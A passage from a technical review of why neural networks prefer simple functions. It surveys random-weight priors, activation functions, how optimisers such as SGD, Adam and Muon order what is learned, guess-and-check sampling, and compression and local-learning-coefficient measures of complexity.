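The 2018 network used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Changing the spread of the random weights hardly affects the prior of such a network. One reason is that, if the network has no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies its output by a positive number and leaves the sign unchanged. Since researchers couldn't vary the preference much, they couldn't show that it caused good generalisation.

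Mingard and colleagues therefore switched to tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The behavior of a network of these units depends strongly on σ_w, the standard deviation of its weights. In the ordered regime, where σ_w is small, each layer makes the signals from two different inputs more alike, until after many layers the network responds to both in the same way. In the chaotic regime, where σ_w is large, many units have outputs near −1 or 1, and a small difference between the inputs can flip some of them from one extreme to the other. The signals then grow less alike with each layer.

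In the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and very large σ_w, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin tosses. Each of the 2^128 functions is then equally likely, so the network has no preference, as Mingard and colleagues prove in the 2023 version. In their finite networks, the preference weakened gradually as σ_w rose from 1 to 8.

### Likely functions and typical draws

A plot of frequency against complexity is easy to misread, because the most probable outcome can be simple even when a typical outcome is not. Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. The most probable record of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is also one of the simplest. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular record with 60 heads. But its probability is only 7 × 10^(−23), and there are about 10^28 different records with 60 heads, so a typical record looks disordered.

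The same thing can happen with functions. About 2^K strings have complexity K, because there are roughly that many descriptions of K bits. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the functions of complexity K have a total probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). The table gives the results for complexities from 1 to 128 bits.

| α | Probability of one 20-bit function relative to one 120-bit function | Share of draws above 118 bits | Share of draws at 64 bits or below |
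| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 10^15 | 97% | almost none |
| 0.9 | 10^27 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 10^30 | 8% | 50% |

With α = 0.9, a simple function is 10²⁷ times as likely as a complex one, but only 1% of draws come from the simpler half of the complexity scale.

Mingard and colleagues found that their network with σ_w = 1 was close to the last row, with draws spread almost evenly over complexity. They estimate that with σ_w = 8, each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10^(−39), so each of these simple functions would turn up about three times in 100 trillion draws, and nearly all the functions this network produced were complex.

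"This network favours simple functions" can therefore mean that each simple function is more likely than each complex one, or that a randomly drawn function is usually simple. Anyone measuring a prior should report the distribution of complexity across draws as well as the probabilities of individual functions. The α = 1 case resembles Solomonoff's prior, though Sterkenburg doubts that such resemblances explain much.

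### Predicting what training finds

To find out whether the prior matters after training, Mingard and colleagues chose a target function, trained a network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no training errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. A random choice among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data would get half of the test inputs wrong on average.

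On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8, and the gap narrowed as the targets became more complex. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically found more complex functions. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues also report that a network can do worse than chance on parity. A very short program can compute parity, so the preference isn't simply for short programs in an ordinary programming language.

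They then tried to predict the trained networks from the untrained ones. By Bayes' rule, the functions that fit the training data keep their relative prior probabilities. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For instance, a function with 8 errors among the 128 inputs has roughly a one-in-three chance of fitting 16 examples. Averaged over training sets, this gives

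P(f | m examples) ∝ P(f) (1 − ε(f))^m.

The calculation groups functions by complexity because there are too many to evaluate one by one. For each level, it averages (1 − ε)^m over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplies that average by the share of random draws at that level. The result predicts the complexity of the trained network's function. This prediction captured the main trends for both values of σ_w, three targets and different amounts of training data, although the calculation doesn't include gradient descent.

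This is good evidence that much of the preference exists before training starts. Changing σ_w changes the starting point of gradient descent as well as the prior, but if the starting point were responsible for most of the difference, a calculation that ignores training should have failed. The optimiser may still add smaller preferences.

The method is more limited for forecasting. Calculating ε requires knowing the target function, which is what a learner is supposed to find. The method also predicts only the function's complexity, and functions of equal complexity can give different answers on a new input. In principle, drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training data would avoid both problems, but random draws almost never fit a large training set.

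The same pattern appeared in less complete tests on images. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures made more errors when σ_w was larger. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the smaller σ_w shrank. These networks were too big for them to calculate the Bayesian prediction.

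### What depth does

*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) derives an exact prior for a more abstract kind of network. Each layer has k nodes, except the top layer, which has one, and every node computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all k values below it. *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, 2026) gives a short derivation.

A Boolean function of k inputs has a truth table with 2^k rows. Adding a random layer at the bottom sends each possible input to a random row of the old table, and the new function returns the value in that row. If i rows of the old table contain a 1, each row of the new table contains a 1 with probability i/2^k, independently of the others. The number of 1s therefore drifts randomly with each added layer. If it reaches 0 or 2^k, it stays there, because every row then contains the same value.

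For k = 2 and one layer, each of the 16 functions has a probability of 6.25 per cent. With four layers, "always true" and "always false" each have a probability of 31 per cent. Each function with one or three 1s in its table has a probability of 3.0 per cent, and each function with two has a probability of 2.3 per cent.

Fink found two effects of depth. First, among the functions that aren't constant, every number of 1s in the truth table becomes almost equally likely. Few tables are nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s, so each of these gets a much larger share of the probability than a balanced table does. Second, the two constant functions become more likely as depth increases. For k inputs, their combined probability reaches one half at about 1.4 × 2^k layers, which is roughly 180 layers for seven inputs. A much deeper network almost always computes a constant function, and is equally likely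 to be always true or always false.

The theorem is exact, but it concerns a narrow kind of simplicity, because a function's probability depends only on the number of 1s in its truth table. The function that copies the first of two inputs and the function that takes their exclusive-or each have two 1s in four rows, so they are equally probable at every depth. Real networks favor some functions over others with the same number of 1s. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work on functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, in which the repeating string 0101… came up much more often than the average string. Fink's nodes also compute Boolean functions drawn with equal probability from all possible ones, whereas a neural network's units apply a fixed activation function to a weighted sum.

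The choice of unit can reverse the effect of depth. Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) showed in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* that deep random circuits of AND gates converge on a single function. With majority gates and suitable starting conditions, the distribution becomes uniform over all functions. Extra layers also weaken a tanh network's preference for simple functions in the chaotic regime. Fink conjectures that repeatedly applying irreversible local rules generally produces simple outputs, but majority gates are also irreversible, so the conjecture seems to need some restriction on the rules.

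### Changing the activation function

Engineers can change the preference by changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. In 2024, Teney and others traced the simplicity preference of typical architectures largely to the ReLU activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for activation functions that suit particular datasets better.

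The method represents an activation function by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, which allows smooth curves, sharp jumps and repeated waves. An inner loop trains a network with the current activation function. An outer loop then adjusts the points to reduce the network's error on validation data. Each round starts from new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the activation function also works in later training runs.

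They measured the complexity of a trained network by its total variation, which is the sum of all the rises and falls in its output along a straight line from one training input to another. An output that goes steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again scores 3.

For classifying standard images, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smoothed version of ReLU. When the network instead had to predict the class of the same images as a number, for example outputting 7.0 for a picture of a seven, irregular activation functions gave clearly higher accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

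Learned activation functions also helped with tables of data. On 16 datasets, plain networks generally did worse than decision trees, and networks with learned activations closed the gap. A small change to a table entry, such as a different day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and a network that favours smooth functions has difficulty learning such jumps. Still, low-complexity functions worked best on some of the tables, and ReLU networks did fairly well on those.

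Changing the activation function can also change which feature a network uses as a shortcut. Researchers study shortcuts with collages that join, for example, an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 picture. Both parts predict the label in training, and an ordinary network tends to rely on the digit because it is easier to recognise. Teney and colleagues found that different learned activation functions could steer networks towards different image features. A designer can therefore influence which of the fitting rules a network learns, but only if the designer knows which feature is right and has validation data on which networks that use it score higher.

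Complexity did not account for all the differences. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, networks with ReLU activations and networks with learned activations reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. The search had evidently found some other useful preference that total variation doesn't measure.

### A stronger preference in CLIP models

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, mostly found that weakening the preference made models worse, whereas *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* could leave the impression that it usually improves them. They studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match pictures with text. In two models built on the ResNet architecture, they replaced ReLU with an adjustable smoother function. In a third, built on the vision transformer (ViT), they rescaled the weights of the normalisation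 layers.

Total variation showed no consistent trend across these adjustments, so the researchers divided the model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image (low frequencies) by its sensitivity to fine detail (high frequencies). They treated a higher ratio as a stronger simplicity preference. Smoothing the activation function in the smaller ResNet raised the ratio from 1.6 to 2.4.

They then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The shifted data were two newer test sets for CIFAR-10 and photographs from unfamiliar cameras for iWildCam. The table compares the original setting with the one with the best average score. CIFAR-10 scores are percentages correct, and the shifted score is the average over the two newer test sets. iWildCam scores are F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both missed and mistaken identifications.

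| Model and dataset | Best preference | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Stronger | 96.0 → 96.7 | 88.1 → 89.7 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | Stronger | 96.9 → 97.0 | 89.3 → 90.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | Stronger | 98.1 → 98.0 | 91.5 → 92.0 |
| ResNet-50, iWildCam | Stronger | 42.5 → 46.2 | 27.4 → 27.0 |
| ResNet-101, iWildCam | Stronger | 44.4 → 48.0 | 27.5 → 30.9 |
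| ViT-B/16, iWildCam | Weaker | 45.8 → 46.9 | 24.7 → 26.6 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small but fairly consistent. The evidence from iWildCam is less clear, since ResNet-50 gained nothing on the shifted photographs at its best setting. Chang and colleagues suggest that the ViT did better with a weaker preference because it already had the strongest one. That may be right, but a stronger preference also raised the ViT's score on the shifted photographs to 26.6, so the original score may have been low by chance. Picking the best of several settings by their test scores also exaggerates the gains somewhat.

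A stronger preference lowered accuracy under deliberate attack. With one standard method of making tiny, misleading changes to images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41 per cent at the original setting to 27 per cent at the setting that was best for CIFAR-10.

The two sets of results are compatible because Teney and colleagues also found that a slightly smoothed ReLU suits image classification. Their large gains from more complex functions came from other tasks. How strongly a model should favour smooth functions depends on the task, so whether it benefits from more smoothing or less depends on how strong its preference already is.

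Whether a simplicity preference helps on shifted data also depends on the kind of shift. The newer CIFAR-10 test sets contain the same ten kinds of object, and the broad shapes that identified them in training still do. In a collage, the shift can break the link between the digit and the label, and a stronger preference for the digit would then make the errors worse. Predicting whether a preference will help therefore requires knowing which simple features the network uses and whether they will still predict the right answer, as well as how strong the preference is.

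## Finding what the optimiser adds

Drawing random weights measures a network's preference before training. Training can add another preference, because the optimiser follows a particular path from the starting weights to weights that fit the data. For very simple networks, researchers can calculate that path exactly.

### Strong patterns first

A network with two layers of weights, U and V, and no activation function computes VUx for an input x. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each linking one direction among the inputs to one direction among the outputs with a strength s, called a singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of patterns with non-zero strength.

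If the starting weights are small and line up with these patterns, each pattern evolves independently. Let u and v be its weights in the two layers, and σ = uv the strength learned so far. With squared error and very small steps, gradient descent gives

du/dt = v(s − σ) and dv/dt = u(s − σ).

If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ), so σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

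where σ₀ is the starting value. A pattern reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/σ₀ − 1)/(2s). Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, this is proportional to 1/s.

Suppose the data contain two patterns, with s = 4 and s = 1, and both start at σ₀ = 0.001. The strong pattern is half learned at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. At time 2, the network has learned almost all of the strong pattern and 5 per cent of the weak one, so its map is close to rank 1. The rank grows to 2 as the network learns the weak pattern. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives this theory and concludes that a network learns stronger input-output relationships sooner.

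Given enough time, this network learns both patterns and reaches the same map regardless of which it learns first. The order affects which rule it ends up with only if training stops early, or if the first patterns learned already fit the data and leave no error to drive further learning.

### Equal steps in every direction

Muon, a fast optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, removes this sequence in the same example. It orthogonalises the update for each weight matrix, which means setting the strengths of all the update's patterns to about 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version called Spectral GD, which orthogonalises exactly and leaves out momentum, the running average of past gradients that Muon uses.

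Under Spectral GD, u and v each grow at rate 1 until their product reaches s. Starting from zero,

σ(t) = min(t², s).

Both patterns grow together, and the weak one finishes first, at time 1 compared with time 2. In general, the time needed is √s.

| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Spectral GD, s = 4 | Spectral GD, s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
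| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4 | 1 |

(The time units of the two methods are not comparable, so only the order within each method matters.)

Gradient descent is slow here because it passes close to saddle points, where the gradient almost vanishes although the error is still high. Spectral GD avoids these points, and the change that makes it faster also removes the preference for low rank during training.

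### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained an ordinary image network on MNIST digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so the handwriting and the pixel both identified the label. In their misaligned test images, each digit had the pixel for the digit before it. A network shown a 7 with the pixel for 6 answers 7 if it follows the handwriting and 6 if it follows the pixel.

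They compared Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The SGD network relied on the handwriting for much longer, and at the end of training it still followed the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Simple classifiers could detect both features in the last hidden layer of either network, so the two networks had learned the same features but weighted them differently. The linear theory doesn't predict this final difference, because in that theory both methods end with the same strengths, but it is a better guide to the order of learning.

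On digits without the added pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, and a lower one if it had been bright. The table above suggests why. When the handwriting is the strong pattern, gradient descent has learned little else by time 2, while Spectral GD has also learned all of the pixel pattern. When the pixel is the strong pattern, gradient descent has learned almost none of the handwriting by then, while Spectral GD has learned all of it.

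Using this to predict a real system's behaviour requires measuring feature strength. In the linear network, strength is a singular value of the data. For the image network, Dragutinović and colleagues inferred strength from the network's answers, so it can't be used to predict those answers independently. Varying the brightness is a better test because the experimenter controls it. Their use of peak accuracy also somewhat favours both optimisers, since choosing when to stop requires test images without the pixel.

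### Shared structure and memorised pairs

In the routing task, a linear network has to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output channels. Each input format represents the numbers with its own set of vectors and has its own encoder, and each output channel has its own decoder. All routes share one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output combinations.

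SGD and Spectral GD both fitted those 14 combinations perfectly. The SGD network also got the other 35 right, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs. The Spectral GD network had memorised the 14 combinations and failed on the other 35. Its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank (a count of patterns that gives little weight to faint ones).

Dragutinović and colleagues explain the difference by the number of routes that share a solution. Under SGD, a solution shared by many routes receives a gradient from all of them, so it grows faster than separate solutions for each route. Orthogonalising removes this advantage. Here the order of learning did determine which rule the model learned, among rules that fit the training data equally well.

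They found a similar difference in a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It learned to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. With a skip of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The training skips were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test skip was −2. The SGD transformer predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as skip 2, while the Muon transformer did poorly. In a simplified transformer, they had already proved that gradient descent learns the attention heads one at a time and Spectral GD learns them all together. (An attention head is a unit that selects which earlier parts of the sequence to use.)

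Adam, the most widely used optimiser for large networks, also failed on the unseen skip. A version of it succeeded when the researchers switched on the weights gradually, one head at a time, although the result varied greatly with the learning rate. This is fairly direct evidence that the order of learning matters, because the intervention changed the order but not the optimiser. Training with Muon on the skips one after another did not help.

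However, SGD also failed on the unseen skip when the researchers used cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation or additional feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in language models. So the experiment gives little reason to expect that a large language model would generalise better if trained with SGD. Training one that way is also hard because SGD is unstable at that scale.

### Adam and SGD

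Adam divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Muon does something similar for patterns. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies Adam's effect on a problem with three clusters of points. One class is a single cluster on the left, and the other is two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary bends around the left cluster.

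For data that form clusters in a plane, gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network has been proved to learn a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal coordinate. A second proof covers sign descent, a simplified Adam that moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that reduces the error. Under sign descent, the network's units also turn towards the upper and lower clusters, and the boundary bends. In one experiment with Adam itself, the bent boundary raised accuracy on new data by only 0.32 percentage points.

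The gains were much larger when the data shifted. In one task, every 0 in the training images had a red patch in the corner and every 1 or 2 had a green one, and the test images swapped the colours. Another task used collages of a digit and a vehicle. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95 per cent of the time. The collage scores are for the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle. In a third task, the label was a complicated function of eight binary inputs, and another input gave a simple but imperfect clue to the label.

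| Test | SGD | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits with the patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Collages, worst combination | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Same, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Same collages, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary inputs | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The network trained with Adam scored 14.2 per cent on the collages, which shows that it still relied heavily on the digit. Retraining the last layer raised both networks' scores a great deal, so both had learned something useful about the vehicles but made little use of it. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam did better on the worst-scoring groups in two image benchmarks and two text benchmarks, all of them standard.

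These results are consistent with the pixel experiment, in which SGD could beat both Adam and Muon. Vasudeva and colleagues chose tasks in which the misleading feature was the simpler one, and they say learning richer features is not always desirable. An optimiser that learns strong features first helps when the strong feature is the intended one and hurts when it is a shortcut.

### The same optimiser with different settings

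An optimiser's preference can also depend on batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that small batches can restore the sequential learning that Muon otherwise lacks. Suppose two patterns have gradients of 0.4 and 0.1. Orthogonalising turns both into 1. But if a small batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, each gradient sometimes has the wrong sign, the weaker one more often. The average updates are then 0.31 and 0.08, close to the original ratio of 4 to 1.

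In the equations for a two-layer network trained by Spectral GD with a lot of noise, a pattern with s = 4 takes half as long to learn as one with s = 1. It takes roughly a quarter as long under gradient descent and twice as long under noiseless Spectral GD. The noise therefore only partly restores the sequence seen under gradient descent, although additional layers strengthen it.

Batch size can also determine which perfectly fitting solution the optimiser reaches. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a linear model in which each coefficient was a product of 20 weights, using data from a rule with five non-zero coefficients. Sign descent on the full dataset fitted the data with many non-zero coefficients, but with small batches it recovered the five. The evidence is weaker in larger networks. Quadrupling the batch size in a language model with 162 million parameters raised the total effective rank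 of its weights by at most 0.6 per cent. Small batches also do not guarantee a simple solution, since Spectral GD memorised the routing pairs even though it trained on random batches.

Details of the implementation matter too. Muon only approximates orthogonalising, by applying a polynomial several times, and it divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, studied how these details affect linear classifiers trained on the full dataset. In one example, training keeps increasing the classifier's score, 2w₁ + w₂. Gradient descent drives the ratio w₁/w₂ to 2, while exact orthogonalising keeps it at 1. With the usual five applications of the standard polynomial and no added constant, the ratio stays between 0.56 and 0.75.

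Wu and colleagues proved that Muon with the constant included eventually selects the same direction as gradient descent. As the error shrinks, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant. Muon then divides by a nearly fixed number, so its update is nearly proportional to the gradient. The theorem describes the limit of very long training, and a larger constant makes this change happen sooner. Whether large networks ever reach this stage is unknown.

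### Networks found without gradient descent

Researchers can also remove the optimiser. In a method called guess and check, they draw random weights until a network fits every training example, then test it on new data. Chiang and others (2023) reported that such networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained ones with similar training loss. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that, of the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) attributed the result to the architecture's preference for simple functions, because the result disappeared when they used an architecture designed to lack that preference.

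Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and others had compared SGD with guess and check using starting weights that held SGD back. The weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network fitted the training examples, and SGD almost stopped there. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell 0s from 7s using 16 examples. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new digits and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess and check did not change, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network leaves its classifications the same.

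Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged, which suggests that the architecture was responsible for the effect of depth. These findings may not hold in other settings. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, a simpler problem.

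Guess and check is practical only for very small datasets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 examples with a method from physics. The method changes a few weights at a time, and the more often it has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it is to return there. The size of this adjustment shows how common each combination is among all possible weight settings, and therefore which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit the training data perfectly. The table gives the MNIST results for the paper's basic network, whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

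| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient training, full batch | Gradient training, small batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the data grew, but at 600 images it was still 5 to 14 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data increase.

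The trend is less clear when measured by errors. In the full-batch comparison above, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. With small batches, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The gradient method was a form of Adam adapted to two-valued weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of plain SGD.

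These experiments, together with Mingard and colleagues' success in predicting trained networks from untrained ones, suggest that much of the simplicity preference comes from the architecture and a substantial further part comes from the optimiser. The proportions are unlikely to be fixed, since they change with the amount of data, the starting weights and the network's width.

### What to record about an optimiser

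*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that choosing an optimiser builds in an inductive bias, just as choosing an architecture does. An auditor therefore needs enough detail about the training to repeat it and change one setting at a time.

| What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Optimiser and software version, including which weights it updates | Dragutinović and colleagues used Muon for some weights and Adam for the rest in the pixel task |
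| Batch size | Small batches can restore sequential learning |
| Distribution and scale of the starting weights | They moved SGD from 83.6 to 96.3 per cent in the work of Peleg and Hein |
| Learning rates and their schedule | Success on the unseen skip varied with the learning rate |
| Momentum, weight decay and any stabilising constant | The constant can change which solution Muon finally selects |
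| For Muon, the polynomial and how often it is applied | Both can change the ratio between weights |
| Loss function | Cross-entropy removed SGD's success on the unseen skip |
| Stopping point and saved checkpoints | Reliance on the pixel changed during training |

The auditor can measure the optimiser's effect by retraining the same architecture on the same data with another optimiser, using several random seeds and stopping at a similar training loss. Each optimiser needs its own tuned learning rate, or the comparison may repeat the problem with Chiang's starting weights. The auditor then compares the networks on inputs where the candidate rules disagree, such as the misaligned digits, because networks that differ there can still have similar average test error. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series, the choice of optimiser affected which function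 a network learned even when the test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

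## Measuring the complexity of a trained network

Two networks can fit their training data equally well while storing very different amounts of information in their weights, as when one has memorised the examples and the other has learned a short general rule. The most direct way to measure this difference is to test how far each network's weights can be compressed before the network gets worse. Training loss does not distinguish the two networks, and neither does the size of the saved file, which depends only on the number of weights.

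### Compressing until the loss rises

A compression test needs a method and a tolerance, which is the rise in loss the tester will accept. Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. With 32 values, each weight takes 5 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32. The tester reduces the number of values until the loss has risen by the tolerance, then records how many bits are left. Factorisation keeps only the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, those with the largest singular values. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but its 50 strongest patterns take only about 100,000 numbers to store.

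DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The researchers trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders after division by 113. At intervals during training, they tried many combinations of rank and rounding, kept those that changed the loss by less than 1, and compressed the results with bzip2. The size of the smallest file was their measure of complexity. In networks trained with penalties on complexity, the file grew during memorisation and shrank as the network began to generalise. Without those penalties, it stayed large and the network never generalised.

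The result depends heavily on the compressor. With bzip2 alone, the curve was almost flat, because random digits left over from the starting weights and training took up most of the file. Rounding without factorisation gave files about twice as large and failed to show the rise and fall in some networks trained with weight decay. A large file may therefore result from a complex network or a poor compressor. Even the smallest files were too large to give a non-vacuous Occam bound.

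### Counting the settings that work

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* why compressibility should track complexity. As in PAC-Bayes bounds, a rule takes few bits to specify if many settings of the weights express it. For example, if the settings that make nearly the same predictions fill 1/1,024 of the weight space, the rule takes 10 bits to specify.

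Let V(ε) be the fraction of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The cost is then log2(1/V(ε)) bits. Three small examples, with every weight between −1 and 1, show how this cost depends on the shape of the loss:

- For the loss w², the weight must satisfy |w| ≤ ε^(1/2), so V(ε) = ε^(1/2).
- For w⁴, the condition is |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = ε^(1/4).
- For (w₁w₂)², the condition is |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. If |w₁| is below √ε, any w₂ will do. Otherwise |w₂| can be at most √ε/|w₁|. Adding up both cases gives V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

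Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a general law for smooth losses of this kind. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Halving the tolerance costs about λ more bits. The table adds the loss w₁² + w₂² for comparison.

| Loss | λ | m | Bits at ε = 0.01 | Bits at ε = 0.0001 | Bits at ε = 0.000001 |
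| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 20.3 |
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 7.0 |

As with the two-part code for the coin, more data justify finer precision. With n data points, the best ε is proportional to 1/n, which gives the theorem of Urdshals and colleagues. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, the best rule and the data together take an extra

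λ log n − (m−1) log log n

bits, plus an amount that stays bounded as n grows.

BIC's penalty of ½ log n per parameter applies to regular models, where λ is d/2 for d weights and m is 1. Neural networks are singular, meaning that many weight settings compute the same function, so BIC's penalty is too large for them. With a million data points, the penalty for the two weights in (w₁w₂)² is 20 bits, compared with 7 in the table.

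The theorem assumes that the model can express the true distribution exactly and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. For pretraining, they suggest treating each block of text as one data point.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted λ to a single trained network by counting only settings near its weights, w*. They proved that this local learning coefficient (LLC), unlike the weight norm, stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. For example, in a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the norm but not the function or the LLC.

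Mathematicians have exact values only for special families, such as deep linear networks. For other networks, Lau and colleagues sample settings around w* and measure how much worse they are on average:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

The sampler draws a setting w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L is the loss. The γ term keeps the samples near w*, and the theoretically recommended value of β is 1/ln n. If we ignore the γ term, the formula is easy to check on the small examples. For w², the samples are Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so their average loss is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. But for (w₁w₂)², even perfect sampling with a million data points gives about 0.42 instead of 0.5, because the effect of the logarithm fades slowly as n grows.

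The sampler takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step. Lau and colleagues found it accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. When they trained an image network on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, although most of the training losses fell to zero. Nobody knows that network's true LLC, so the estimates are only useful for comparing settings.

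Sampling can fail in several ways. *From Global to Local* (2025) says that the flat directions that make a network singular can make a sampler diverge, and that existing convergence proofs rely on assumptions that probably don't hold for neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues found that the choice of β affects the estimates, although in theory it should cancel out, and that the recommended value was too small for stable sampling. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports LLC estimates of 157 ± 57 for the whole of one small network and 147 ± 2 for a single block. The estimate for one inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) says that tuning the sampler takes a lot of work when there is no known value to tune it against.

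*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the volume at a chosen tolerance directly, which needs far fewer samples than estimating how the volume shrinks.

### The Pythia models

Compression offers an independent check on LLC estimates. If rounding is to keep the loss within ε, the cell of settings that round to the same point should be no larger than the region of good settings. Comparing the two volumes gives

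bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log2(1/ε).

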